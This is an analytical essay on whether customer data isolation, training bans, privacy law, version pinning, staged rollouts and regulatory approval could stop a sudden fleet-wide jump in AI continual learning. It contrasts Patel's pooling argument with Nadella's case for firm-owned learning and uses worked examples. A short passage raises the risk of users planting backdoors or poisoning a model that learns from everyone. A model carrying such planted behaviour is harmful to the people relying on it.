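# Would customer data isolation and staged rollouts prevent a sudden fleet-wide jump in AI learning?

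## What a fleet-wide learning upgrade is, and which controls stand in its way

Continual learning means that an AI model improves from its own work after release and keeps the improvement after the session ends. Today's commercial models lack this ability. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (December 2026) described the models that firms use as needing the same guidance again and again, like new employees. A learning upgrade would be a release that gives deployed copies the ability to learn on the job. It would be fleet-wide if it reached all the running copies of a provider's models, across all customers and products. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, raises the prospect of a base model that changes every day based on millions of work sessions. Whether that could happen suddenly depends partly on research.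 It also depends on contracts that forbid training on customer data, data isolation between customers, privacy law, customers' habit of staying on old versions, and slow approvals.

### How providers train, freeze and serve a model

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them until the model gives useful responses. Further rounds shape its tone and which requests it refuses, and then the company freezes the weights and releases the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a model in a chat has no effect on its weights. To improve the model, the company trains it again and releases a new version.

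Companies freeze weights for practical reasons. New training tends to overwrite old abilities, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current models are largely static. *Memento-Skills* (2026) puts more stress on the cost and complexity of constant updates. Freezing weights also has a safety benefit, according to Transformer, because hostile users could teach a model to be racist if every conversation changed it.

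Once the weights are fixed, a provider loads them onto many machines, which handle every customer's requests. Each customer is a tenant, with a separate space for its data and settings on a shared service. Two competing banks can query identical weights in the same second without either seeing the other's questions. Sharing also saves money, because a model needs many simultaneous requests to use its hardware fully. For a model like the Chinese DeepSeek V3, Patel's rough estimate is more than 2,400 responses at once. Most customers therefore have no copy to themselves, which makes the phrase "each copy learns from its customer" slightly misleading. For one customer's experience to stay with that customer, somebody has to keep a separate file of notes or a separate set of altered weights.

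AI models can already use written notes to carry knowledge between conversations without any change to their weights. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a feature that lets a model check a directory of text files before it starts a task, write down what it learns, and read the files in later conversations. The customer's own application stores the files, so the customer can open, correct or delete them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar system in the company's coding product, where each session begins with a fresh context window (the text that a model can take in at one time) and notes carry knowledge from one session to the next.

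Notes can substantially improve an agent's performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts and corrections from its past tasks in an external memory. On single attempts it succeeded 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. Patel doubts that notes are enough for whole jobs. He imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each reading the previous student's notes, and argues that no amount of notes would let the last student play well on the first try. The experiment doesn't test this argument, which concerns skills that nobody can write down.

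Changed weights might carry such skills. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a model can use experience stored in its weights without looking anything up, and may generalize beyond the case that produced the change. But engineers can no longer easily locate or remove a given piece of experience. A weight edit also leaves no record of the fact it overwrote or how to restore it, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives a user's birthday as an example of a fact that is hard to locate in the weights, and reports that most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

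### Shipping, local learning and pooling

Discussions of a sudden jump in AI learning tend to conflate three events: a provider ships a learning algorithm to the copies of its model, each copy learns from its own customer, and the provider merges what the copies learned into one model that serves everybody (pooling). Each event can happen without the next, and they need quite different permissions.

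Suppose two rival wholesalers of building materials, Firm A and Firm B, rent the same accounting agent from one provider. On March 1 the provider ships a version that can learn. That morning both agents make the same mistakes they made in February, because neither has learned anything yet.

Over the spring, the finance staff at Firm A correct their agent on supplier rebates. The firm's largest supplier pays back 4% at year's end if orders pass a certain volume, and the agent must book a share of that each month. Firm B's agent learns to handle one carrier's unusual freight invoices. By June each agent is clearly better at its own firm's books, but Firm A's agent is no better at freight invoices.

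In July the provider pools what its customers' agents have learned, and Firm B's agent now handles rebates properly, though nobody at Firm B taught it to. Most of what the agent gained is ordinary bookkeeping knowledge, which an accountant would take from one employer to the next. But the lesson came from Firm A's ledgers, and if the 4% figure came with it, Firm B has its rival's purchasing terms. Firm A would have trouble checking, because nobody can point to where in the weights the figure would be.

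Companies already sell early forms of local learning. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory retrains open models on feedback from a customer's own applications, and that its clients include the legal AI company Harvey. Noeri, a lab that launched with $110 million, promises customers ownership of the models they develop and sends each change to a person for approval. Software from Devotion AI Labs, the subject of the Tech.eu article, learns how one organization works and rewrites prompts before they reach the large model, which stays unchanged.

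At least one product, the code editor Cursor, also pools data from its users to train its own AI model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, tests for regressions, and deploys the result. This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day.

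The Composer case shows that a company can pool learning across customers without first learning locally at each one. Cursor trains one shared model directly on everyone's sessions, so it has no separate learners to merge later. In the comparison that Jackson and colleagues report, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are useful but far from a jump, and they came in a field where feedback arrives within an hour, whereas accounting errors may not surface until the audit.

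### Which control reaches which event

Bans on training with customer data affect whether AI companies can pool what they collect from different customers. OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that by default it does not train its models on data from its business products or its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Cursor makes the same promise in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* to anyone who turns on Privacy Mode. With the mode off, Cursor may train on code and prompts. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can lock it. In its guidance page *Cursor*, the British environment department, Defra, rules out the data-collecting mode for government work.

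None of this prevents a provider from developing a learning algorithm on its own data and releasing it to customers who have never shared any text. Whether local learning is allowed depends on how the restriction is worded, since a firm that forbids training for everyone's benefit may be willing to pay for training for its own. OpenAI's list of commitments includes both no training on business data by default and custom models that are "yours alone to use".

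A ban also restricts only what a firm contributes, not what it receives. Firm A can refuse all training on its data and still get the July model, including whatever that model learned from Firm B's freight invoices. If enough other customers consent, the firms that refuse get the upgrade too.

Tenant separation restricts local learning less than it restricts pooling, because local learning can happen entirely inside one customer's space, while pooling requires something to leave it. In federated learning, for example, participants send model updates to a central server but keep the raw data. Isolating the ledgers therefore does not by itself stop pooling. To stop it, the rules must also cover updates derived from the ledgers.

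Privacy law applies to data about identifiable people, and ledgers contain a lot of it, including records of employees on the payroll, sole traders and customers in arrears. The law can therefore apply to local learning as well as pooling. If a former employee of Firm A has a right to deletion, the firm can quickly erase a line from a notes file, but removing the same fact from a model's weights is much harder.

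Version pinning means that a customer stays on one snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises not to change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the company never updates the weights behind an existing model ID and gives any new version a new ID. The software around the model, such as its safety classifiers, can still change. Firms pin versions because new ones can break existing applications. For example, the November 2026 entry for GPT-6.2 in OpenAI's *Changelog* refers developers to a migration guide because the release changed how the service handles edited conversations and top-level instructions.

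Pinning delays shipping only until the provider retires the pinned snapshot. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5.1 snapshot of November 13, 2025 on April 1, 2027, so a customer who pinned it on release would have about sixteen and a half months. Pinning also conflicts with learning in the weights, because a snapshot that never changes cannot learn. A provider would have to issue new IDs constantly or exempt the learned part from its promise to keep the snapshot unchanged. Notes don't conflict with pinning, because they can accumulate outside the model for as long as it runs.

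In a staged rollout, the provider releases a version to a small group and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a shadow release, in which the new version runs on real traffic but users don't see its answers, and a canary release, in which a few users get the new version first. It recommends automatic criteria for accepting or withdrawing the update in both. Commercial considerations also shape the stages. When OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it started with eligible paid plans, and access in managed workplaces could depend on an administrator's settings. Staged rollouts slow a bad version more than a good one. Cursor, for example, fits its regression tests into the five-hour cycle.

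Regulatory approval matters where an outside body has to sign off on a system before use. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", because test reports, security reviews and external approvals all apply to one specific set of weights. The paper proposes a learning method that leaves the released file unchanged, but it is unclear whether an inspector would accept that. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, a co-founder of Noeri, similarly observed at Davos that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after deployment, Transformer reported. Approval could therefore delay both the first release and each later change from learning.

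| Control | Shipping the algorithm | Local learning | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | No effect | Depends on the wording | Stops the customer's contribution, not its access to the result |
| Tenant separation | No effect | Permits it | Stops it if the rules cover derived updates |
| Privacy law | Little effect | Can limit it where data identify people | Can limit it where data identify people |
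| Version pinning | Delays it until the customer moves or the snapshot retires | Stops changes to weights, not notes | Delays receipt, not contribution |
| Staged rollout | Slows it and can halt it | Little effect, unless the provider tests each customer's updates | Slows each merged version and can halt it |
| Regulatory approval | Delays it in regulated uses | May apply again at each change | May apply again at each merged version |

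If the provider wants to ship an algorithm and regulators eventually agree, the controls in the table can at most delay it, but some of them can block pooling. The claim that enterprise customers would never allow a fleet-wide jump may therefore be true of pooling but not of shipping.

### What would count as a sudden fleet-wide jump

Calling an upgrade "simultaneous" requires a time limit, and three months is a reasonable one. The cases above range from five hours for Cursor to sixteen months for a pinned GPT-5.1. OpenAI's pointer to the latest ChatGPT model, listed in its changelog as "chat-latest", was updated on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, or every six to nine weeks, so users who take whatever model ChatGPT gives them are upgraded well within three months. Developers who wait until their model's retirement date often take longer. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations*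 records six months' notice for a group of image models, from June 2 to December 1, 2026.

An upgrade is "fleet-wide" here if it reaches more than half of a provider's total use, measured by work done. Counting accounts would be a poor measure of how much of the work has changed, because a provider may have millions of casual users and a few thousand firms whose agents run all day. For pooling, the share of use that supplies experience should be measured separately from the share that receives the merged model, because experience from a small share of use could go into a model that serves a large share.

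"Commercially implausible" is a weaker claim than "technically impossible". A jump is technically impossible if no method exists for it, and commercially implausible if a provider could do it but would lose more in departing customers, discounts and legal trouble than it gained. Composer is already an example of pooled learning in coding, so that kind of learning is technically possible. Merging many separately trained forks back into one model may be harder, which Patel concedes, though he expects a solution in time. The commercial claim depends on prices and alternatives, such as whether Firm A would still refuse to let its data be pooled if the provider offered to halve its bill, or if Firm B had already agreed.

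## The case that one model will learn every job at once

Patel made the best-known case for a sudden jump in AI learning through pooling in a June 2025 essay for his own outlet, the Dwarkesh Podcast. He was explaining why he expected AI to transform the economy later than some of his guests did. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays, and he rated the models five out of ten on such tasks. They improved when he corrected them during a session, but lost the improvement when it ended. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves. He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

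The same diagnosis leads Patel to expect a great deal once models can learn. People can't copy a skill into a colleague's head, but copies of a model could combine what they learn, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He wrote that such a system might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly, without any further algorithmic progress. A model competent at accounting, litigation and chip design would already exceed any human in breadth, even if it didn't beat the best accountant at accounting.

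### Four premises

With what Patel has added since, the argument needs four premises:

1. A model can learn on the job about as well as a person does.
2. Copies of it work in many firms and occupations.
3. The provider can merge what the copies learn into one model.
4. The merged model attracts more users, whose work teaches it more.

Contracts and data rules have little bearing on the first premise. Version pinning, staged rollouts and regulatory approval are more relevant to the second, but Patel expects them to cause little delay. He attributes slow adoption to what the models can't do, and a heading in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes economic diffusion lag as "cope for missing capabilities".

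Training bans, tenant separation and privacy law count directly against the third premise. They count against the fourth only indirectly, because they leave the merged model with less to learn from.

How much customers' refusals would hurt a provider depends on whether it can get the same lessons elsewhere. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that it often can't. AI companies now train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. This works well for coding because a thousand agents can work on identical copies of one problem. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing the same checkout on its website, though engineers can build imitation websites at some expense. Nobody can build an imitation of a court case or an election that runs a thousand times and gives the true result. For such work, Patel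 thinks the most valuable information appears only in deployment. He estimates that 30–50% of AI companies' computing power goes to serving users, and complains that this currently does nothing to improve the model.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt emphasized computing power more in his reply to the 2025 essay, reprinted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and that AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as much from each example as the best humans do, with similar computation, would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He inferred that machine learning will either remain less efficient than human learning or need more computation per example, and heavy computing requirements could slow the jump.

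A provider would hardly need Firm A's ledgers if computing power is the main limit, but it would need records from a great many firms if Patel is right about court cases and elections. Customers' refusals to share data matter most in jobs that a provider can't rehearse.

### How providers might win consent

In his eight predictions of August 7, 2026, Patel addressed business customers' likely objection that they would become locked in to one AI provider. He noted that switching models now takes almost no effort, since he can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once an agent has spent months learning a firm's habits, leaving its provider would be like firing an experienced employee and training a replacement from scratch. The provider could then charge high margins. Patel expects firms to foresee this and try to avoid it, but he doubts they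 will give up an agent that improves with each session.

Local learning alone is enough to create that dependence. A provider that also wants to pool learning across customers has to give them another reason to agree, and Patel suggests two. The provider could subsidize customers who allow training on their sessions, especially on hard and economically important work, much as Google gives away search. It could also withhold its very best models from any firm that refuses.

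Patel doesn't estimate the size of the subsidy. His comparison with search also makes the idea look better than it is, because people who search the web mostly give up information about themselves, whereas Firm A's sessions contain its supplier's terms and its customers' debts. Providers would probably pay most to learn from the work that firms most want to keep secret. Withholding the best model would work well for a provider with a long lead, or against customers who already depend on its agent, but a firm that can still switch easily would take its business to the next-best provider that asked for no data.

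Patel concedes that merging separately trained forks is difficult. He expects researchers to overcome the problem but does not say how. Even updating a single fork is difficult at present. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, told Patel in September 2026 that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by the usual methods, according to 张's Chinese report on their conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, changes the weights much less and so preserves more of those abilities, but it adds little new knowledge.

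The concession barely weakens Patel's case where customers let the provider collect their sessions, as some of Cursor's users do, because the provider then has no forks to merge. The provider must merge forks when the sessions stay with the customer and only changed weights may leave. Data isolation therefore pushes a provider toward merging, which is technically harder, even where it doesn't forbid pooling.

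Providers also have their own reasons to be careful. Patel asks how a company would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden malicious behavior, in a model that learns from everybody. He adds that almost all current methods for making models behave well assume frozen weights. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan raised the same problem in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), noting that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. A provider that took these problems seriously would spend time filtering and testing each merged version, regardless of what its customers had signed.

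### Gradual arrival

Patel himself expected plenty of warning before the full ability to learn continually arrived. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he wrote that he expected a "broken early version" first, rather than an OpenAI livestream announcing that continual learning was solved, because AI companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly.

In his 2026 predictions, Patel describes another reason for companies to release models quickly. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, Patel argues, a company that waited that long would lose four months of experience, and a rival with a worse model could catch up by releasing first.

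Early versions of this kind of learning may already be on sale. PaperAgent's post *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs* reports that Anthropic has launched a feature called Dreaming, which has agents review their history after a session, and that it raised the share of tasks agents completed at the legal AI company Harvey. The post is a secondhand account, and reviewing one's own history is far from learning every job.

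If learning arrives through a dozen partial releases over three years, no three-month period contains most of the gain, so the change fails the test for "sudden". Yet each release could feed the same shared model. Even a clumsy method that picks up one usable lesson from a hundred sessions will pick up a great many from a hundred million, and after three years the provider could have the model that Patel describes. Gradual arrival makes slow rollouts a much weaker safeguard, because each step is small enough to pass, but training bans and data isolation matter as much as before. It also gives firms time to rewrite their contracts after seeing the first version, and gives providers time to find out which discounts persuade people to share their data.

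The gains would probably come unevenly across occupations too. Gradient Flow guesses in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* that learning in the weights will first appear in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback. Coding fits that description but litigation doesn't, so even if one model eventually learns every job, it may not learn them all at once.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, also describes a gradual change, but a much faster one. In his reply to Patel, reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a company adds a round of training every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. The method is crude in early 2027, but better ones replace it by the middle of that year. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to take over AI research around then, so an innovation that seems as far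 off as 2032 would arrive within months.

Others doubt that the algorithm will arrive in stages. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compared the lack of continual learning to a limitation that lasts until somebody discovers "a magic trick". His example was reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, the method behind OpenAI's o1. Patel cited o1 as evidence of slow progress because it came two years after GPT-4. Mowshowitz replied that most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that about four months passed between knowing it worked and fully implementing it.

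Patel also predicts "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once continual learning is solved, which seems to conflict with his expectation that early versions will be broken. Both predictions could hold if the early versions are too unreliable to work unsupervised. An agent saves a firm little if someone has to check every invoice it processes, so a modest technical improvement that made checking unnecessary could have a large commercial effect by saving the firm a salary. Even then, the gain from pooling what the copies learn would take time, because they would first have to do the work.

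### Whether the weights have to learn at all

Mowshowitz, the most detailed critic of the 2025 essay, thinks Patel underrates what frozen models can do. He would give the model hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions and examples, let it build its own tools, and rerun an attempt from the same starting point as often as necessary. When Patel complains that Claude Code reverses an optimization because its session summary left out the reason, Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the model will see it next time. Small adapters and occasional retraining could improve the model further. He concludes that current models would transform the economy even if continual learning never came.

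Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He expects someone to solve it eventually but thinks a new type of AI will come out of it.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* gives an example of how notes might be enough. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens at a time, and each task uses half of that and leaves behind 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the provider has released a better model, which receives the notes, compresses them and continues the work. In this way, one company's telephone agent would pass its lessons to its successor without any change to the weights.

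If these critics are right, much of the conflict over pooling disappears. Each firm could keep its lessons in files it controls, while the provider improved the shared model by ordinary training and shipped it to everyone. A fleet-wide jump could still happen, but customers' data would play little part in it. Patel responds in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a store of text that grows with every user can't scale, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalize. The 50-day example covers one agent in one job, so it doesn't answer his objection about scale.

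A different objection comes from the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is massively more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton and Javed agree with Patel that learning must continue after release. But if any agent can only roughly approximate the world, one model that knows every job may do each of them worse than a model that keeps adjusting to one firm.

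### When laboratories expect it

People at Anthropic have made some of the boldest forecasts. According to Transformer, chief executive Dario Amodei said in 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Judging by a Tech.eu article from December 2026, Douglas's forecast has not yet come true in the products firms use, though the article is about a startup that sells a remedy.

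Researchers elsewhere have been more guarded. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left to pursue the problem, said that models don't have a very good way to update their knowledge after a failure, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. Andrej Karpathy, also formerly of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, Transformer reported. In the September 2026 discussion, O'Neill, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Beren Millidge of Zyphra expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and then an hour, and would call the problem solved only when it reached an hour, as 张 recounts. When Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked why superintelligence might not have arrived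 by 2036, Millidge's default explanation included continual learning proving too hard.

Patel gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a human does. Kokotajlo's date was 2028, and Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet on a date before 2032.

Google has published the most concrete technical progress. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) observe that existing models cannot learn continually or move what they pick up in context into long-term parameters. Google Research (2026) presented their method on October 27 as the "sleep framework". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains the cycle. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term memory. During sleep, it takes no input, and the method transfers the information to previously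 dormant parameters so that new facts don't overwrite old ones. The model then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields and trains on those that pass a filter.

In one test, the model learned unfamiliar languages one after another and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary retraining caused forgetting. The mathematics test used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and none of the four reported tests involved thousands of customers teaching one model at the same time. If Google did add the method to its products, Search Engine Journal expects the products' knowledge to change on a regular, unannounced cycle that outsiders couldn't see.

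## The case that each firm will keep its own learning

In *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview, Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive what would happen to Microsoft if another company's model learned every job in the economy and combined the lessons. Nadella agreed that if one model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match and you shut shop". But he denied that the market was heading there. Programmers already use several models, and he thought that no single model's dominance was growing. He compared models to databases, saying that people keep asking whether one database could serve every purpose, but companies keep buying different kinds for different uses.

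Nadella expects continual learning to give widely used models some advantage, which he calls "data liquidity", but he doesn't think they will gain it in every domain, region, market segment and product category at once. He expects a fairly capable open model will always be available, which a company with good data of its own can train further and use instead of an expensive one. He also thinks a provider that tries to own every category will lose the software firms that build on its model. He allows one exception, a model so far ahead of the others that it takes the whole market.

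The variety of models on sale today is weak evidence because those models are frozen, and Patel was asking about models that improve with use. The database comparison has the same flaw, since a database doesn't serve one bank better because another bank has filled it with records. Nadella's denial is also narrower than it seems, because a fleet-wide jump needs only more than half of one provider's use, not every domain in every region. Three competing providers could each pool what their own customers' agents learn without any of them going out of business.

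### Know-how as property

*The Erosion of Corporate Sovereignty* (Gray, 2026) quotes Nadella as saying at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that a firm is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" if it can't put its tacit knowledge (what its staff can do but can't fully explain) into model weights it controls. He called that control sovereignty and ranked the location of the data center as the least important factor in it, according to heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*. On this view, a German manufacturer could keep every file in Frankfurt and still give away its expertise by correcting a model that another company owns.

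*'Human capital is...'* (Paul, 2026) summarizes a June 2026 essay in which Nadella developed the idea. A firm has human capital, meaning its staff's expertise, judgment and relationships, and "token capital", meaning the AI capability it develops and owns. Staff set goals and do the work with AI. The firm trains its agents privately on the records of that work and uses private tests to check whether they are improving at its own business. Better agents then produce better records for the next round of training. The firm can replace the general-purpose model underneath, so its intellectual property is the learning system built on top. It can hand over a task or even a job, but "you can never offload your learning", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*.

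Under this scheme, Firm A would keep its accountants' corrections on supplier rebates and turn them into a test. Next year it could run the test on three providers' models and give the ledger to the one that scored best.

Nadella thinks the alternative would be unstable if a few models absorbed every firm's expertise. He compares it to the first wave of globalization, when outsourcing improved the aggregate economic figures but hollowed out industries, with lasting political consequences. He expects the public to reject "a few models that eat everything they see". But outsourcing went on for decades before the backlash, so even a politically unstable arrangement can last long enough for a fleet-wide jump.

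In July Nadella added an argument he called the Reverse Information Paradox. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) traces it to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Nadella thinks AI shifts the risk from the seller to the buyer, who has to reveal what it knows to get good results and so gives up know-how as well as money. The know-how leaks through prompts, the agents' use of tools and, above all, corrections. He wants a boundary around each firm's data, tests, memory and adapted weights that nothing crosses without consent.

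PPC Land notes that Nadella neither measures the leak nor cites research that does. A boundary that depends on consent also lets firms give that consent in exchange for the discounts Patel proposes.

Customers sometimes object as Nadella would wish. On July 1, 2026, the marketing software company HubSpot published new terms for its Contact Discovery product. One feature drew on participating customers' accounts to build a shared commercial dataset. Customers asked how this related to a separate setting for AI training, and HubSpot withdrew the terms within four days. Those customers were reacting to published terms, though, and a firm may find it harder to notice that its corrections are improving a model.

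Others have sided with Nadella. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, said business customers were privately "livid" with their AI vendors. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, agreed with Karp and called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly that leaves firms with too little leverage.

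None of the three applies the argument to a fleet-wide jump. Applied to such a jump, the argument would be that the most valuable lessons arise inside firms, firms guard them as property, and enough good models are on sale that a firm can refuse to pool its lessons without falling behind. A provider's merged model would then lack those lessons, and AI would improve firm by firm.

Even if all of that is true, it rules out only the pooling of learning across firms. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella says he wants to build a "multi-tenant learning system" that gives every customer its own "hill-climbing machine", meaning AI that keeps improving toward that customer's goals. If Microsoft switched on such a system for all its customers in one quarter, agents at thousands of firms could begin to learn at the same time without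 sharing what they learned.

### When two rivals refuse and when both give in

Suppose two wholesalers, Firm A and Firm B, each decide whether to let their provider pool their sessions. The invented payoffs below are changes in yearly profit, in thousands of dollars, relative to when both firms refuse and their agents learn privately.

When a firm receives its rival's lessons, it gains 30 and the rival loses 50, because the firm can now undercut the rival. The loss is larger than the gain because part of the money goes, through lower prices, to the builders who buy from the two firms.

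The provider can offer the merged model to everyone or only to firms that contribute. The model contains lessons from hundreds of other companies, so a wholesaler that has it takes 40 in profit from one that doesn't.

| Who shares | Everyone gets the merged model | Only contributors get it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Firm A only | A −50, B +30 | A +40, B −40 |
| Firm B only | A +30, B −50 | A −40, B +40 |
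| Both firms | A −20, B −20 | A −20, B −20 |

If everyone gets the model, Firm A does better by refusing, whatever Firm B does. It gets 0 instead of −50 if B refuses, and +30 instead of −20 if B shares. Firm B faces the same choice, so both refuse. The strongest economic argument for Nadella's view is that a firm that agrees to pooling loses by helping to train its rival's assistant. A discount of 20 would make up for the harm when both share, but it wouldn't persuade either firm, because one that dropped out would lose the discount and still end up 30 better off. The provider would have to pay each firm more than 50.

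Restricting access reverses the result. If Firm B refuses to share, Firm A gains 40 by sharing, and its lessons don't reach B because B no longer receives the model. If Firm B shares, Firm A loses 20 if it also shares and 40 if it refuses. Both firms therefore share without any payment from the provider, and each ends up 20 worse off than if both had refused.

This is a problem for Nadella's claim about instability, because both wholesalers dislike the outcome but neither can improve its position by leaving on its own. They would need to refuse together, get help from a regulator, or find another provider.

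Even with another provider available, one firm will probably still share its data while the other refuses. Suppose the other provider offers a model nearly as good and asks for no data, which cuts the advantage of having the merged model from 40 to 10. If Firm B shares, Firm A now prefers to refuse and lose 10. But if Firm B refuses, Firm A can still gain 10 by sharing alone.

Both firms refuse to share only if the advantage disappears or some other drawback of sharing outweighs it. Nadella suggests one such drawback when he warns that customers are giving AI companies the ability to compete with them someday. If each wholesaler counts that risk as a loss of 15, it outweighs the 10 gained by sharing alone, and both refuse. With the original advantage of 40, the same risk would not change either wholesaler's decision.

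The argument for private learning therefore depends heavily on how good the alternatives are. Nolan reports that open models make up 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway of Vercel, which hosts software for developers. That suggests customers can switch to open models for some work, but it doesn't show whether those models can handle a firm's hardest jobs.

How much a leak would hurt Firm A also depends on the lesson. How to book a rebate is ordinary accounting, whereas the 4% figure is a trade secret. Nadella cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of knowledge of a particular time, place and circumstance, and most such knowledge is useless to a company in another trade. A provider could try to pool the bookkeeping and leave out the figure. If that cut Firm A's loss from 50 to 10, Firm A would agree in return for a discount of slightly more than 10, even with the merged model open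 to everyone. But it would have to trust the provider's filter.

### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft would profit if firms followed Nadella's advice. Its Foundry service supported more than 11,000 models in November 2025, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Foundry ties in with Agent 365*. If models become interchangeable, the companies that sell them lose pricing power, and the company that stores customers' data and runs the models gains it. According to MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*, Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, told investors he expects durable spending to go to the platform that coordinates different models. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* notes that Microsoft sells a product for every item on the checklist in Nadella's July essay.

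Microsoft also has to prepare for a weaker position because it will lose exclusive access to OpenAI's research and models in the early 2030s, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026).

None of this makes the argument wrong. In *Satya's Convenient Truth*, Ojha calls Microsoft "the ecosystem business" but still judges that Nadella is "probably right". Microsoft's interests are also mixed, since it has invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic and would share in their success.

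Microsoft's stake matters more to the question of how independent its customers would be. Nadella tells firms to be ready to switch models, but he agreed with Stratechery's interviewer that the deep customization he was promoting was possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models. A firm could take its tests and work records to another provider, but it couldn't load weights tuned for an MAI model into Claude.

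In November 2026, Microsoft announced that it would give customers more control by licensing its models' weights to those who want to adapt them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Althoff cites Alaska Airlines, which owns the weights of a model trained on aircraft repair codes and maintenance information. Owning the weights puts the airline in a much stronger position to resist pooling than a setting in another company's product would.

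### What the private loop still lacks

The education technology writer Michael Feldstein admires the June essay, but in *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026) he argues that what it describes requires innovations in AI design that do not yet exist. In his experience, AI is good at finding patterns of thought in documents, chats and email. The private loop would also have to capture those patterns durably and feed them into a model that keeps changing, which he says is "not a technological given".

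Patel's single model needs much the same breakthrough, so Feldstein's objection doesn't by itself favor pooling. But a private loop can learn only from one firm's experience, and that firm may see a particular kind of dispute twice a year.

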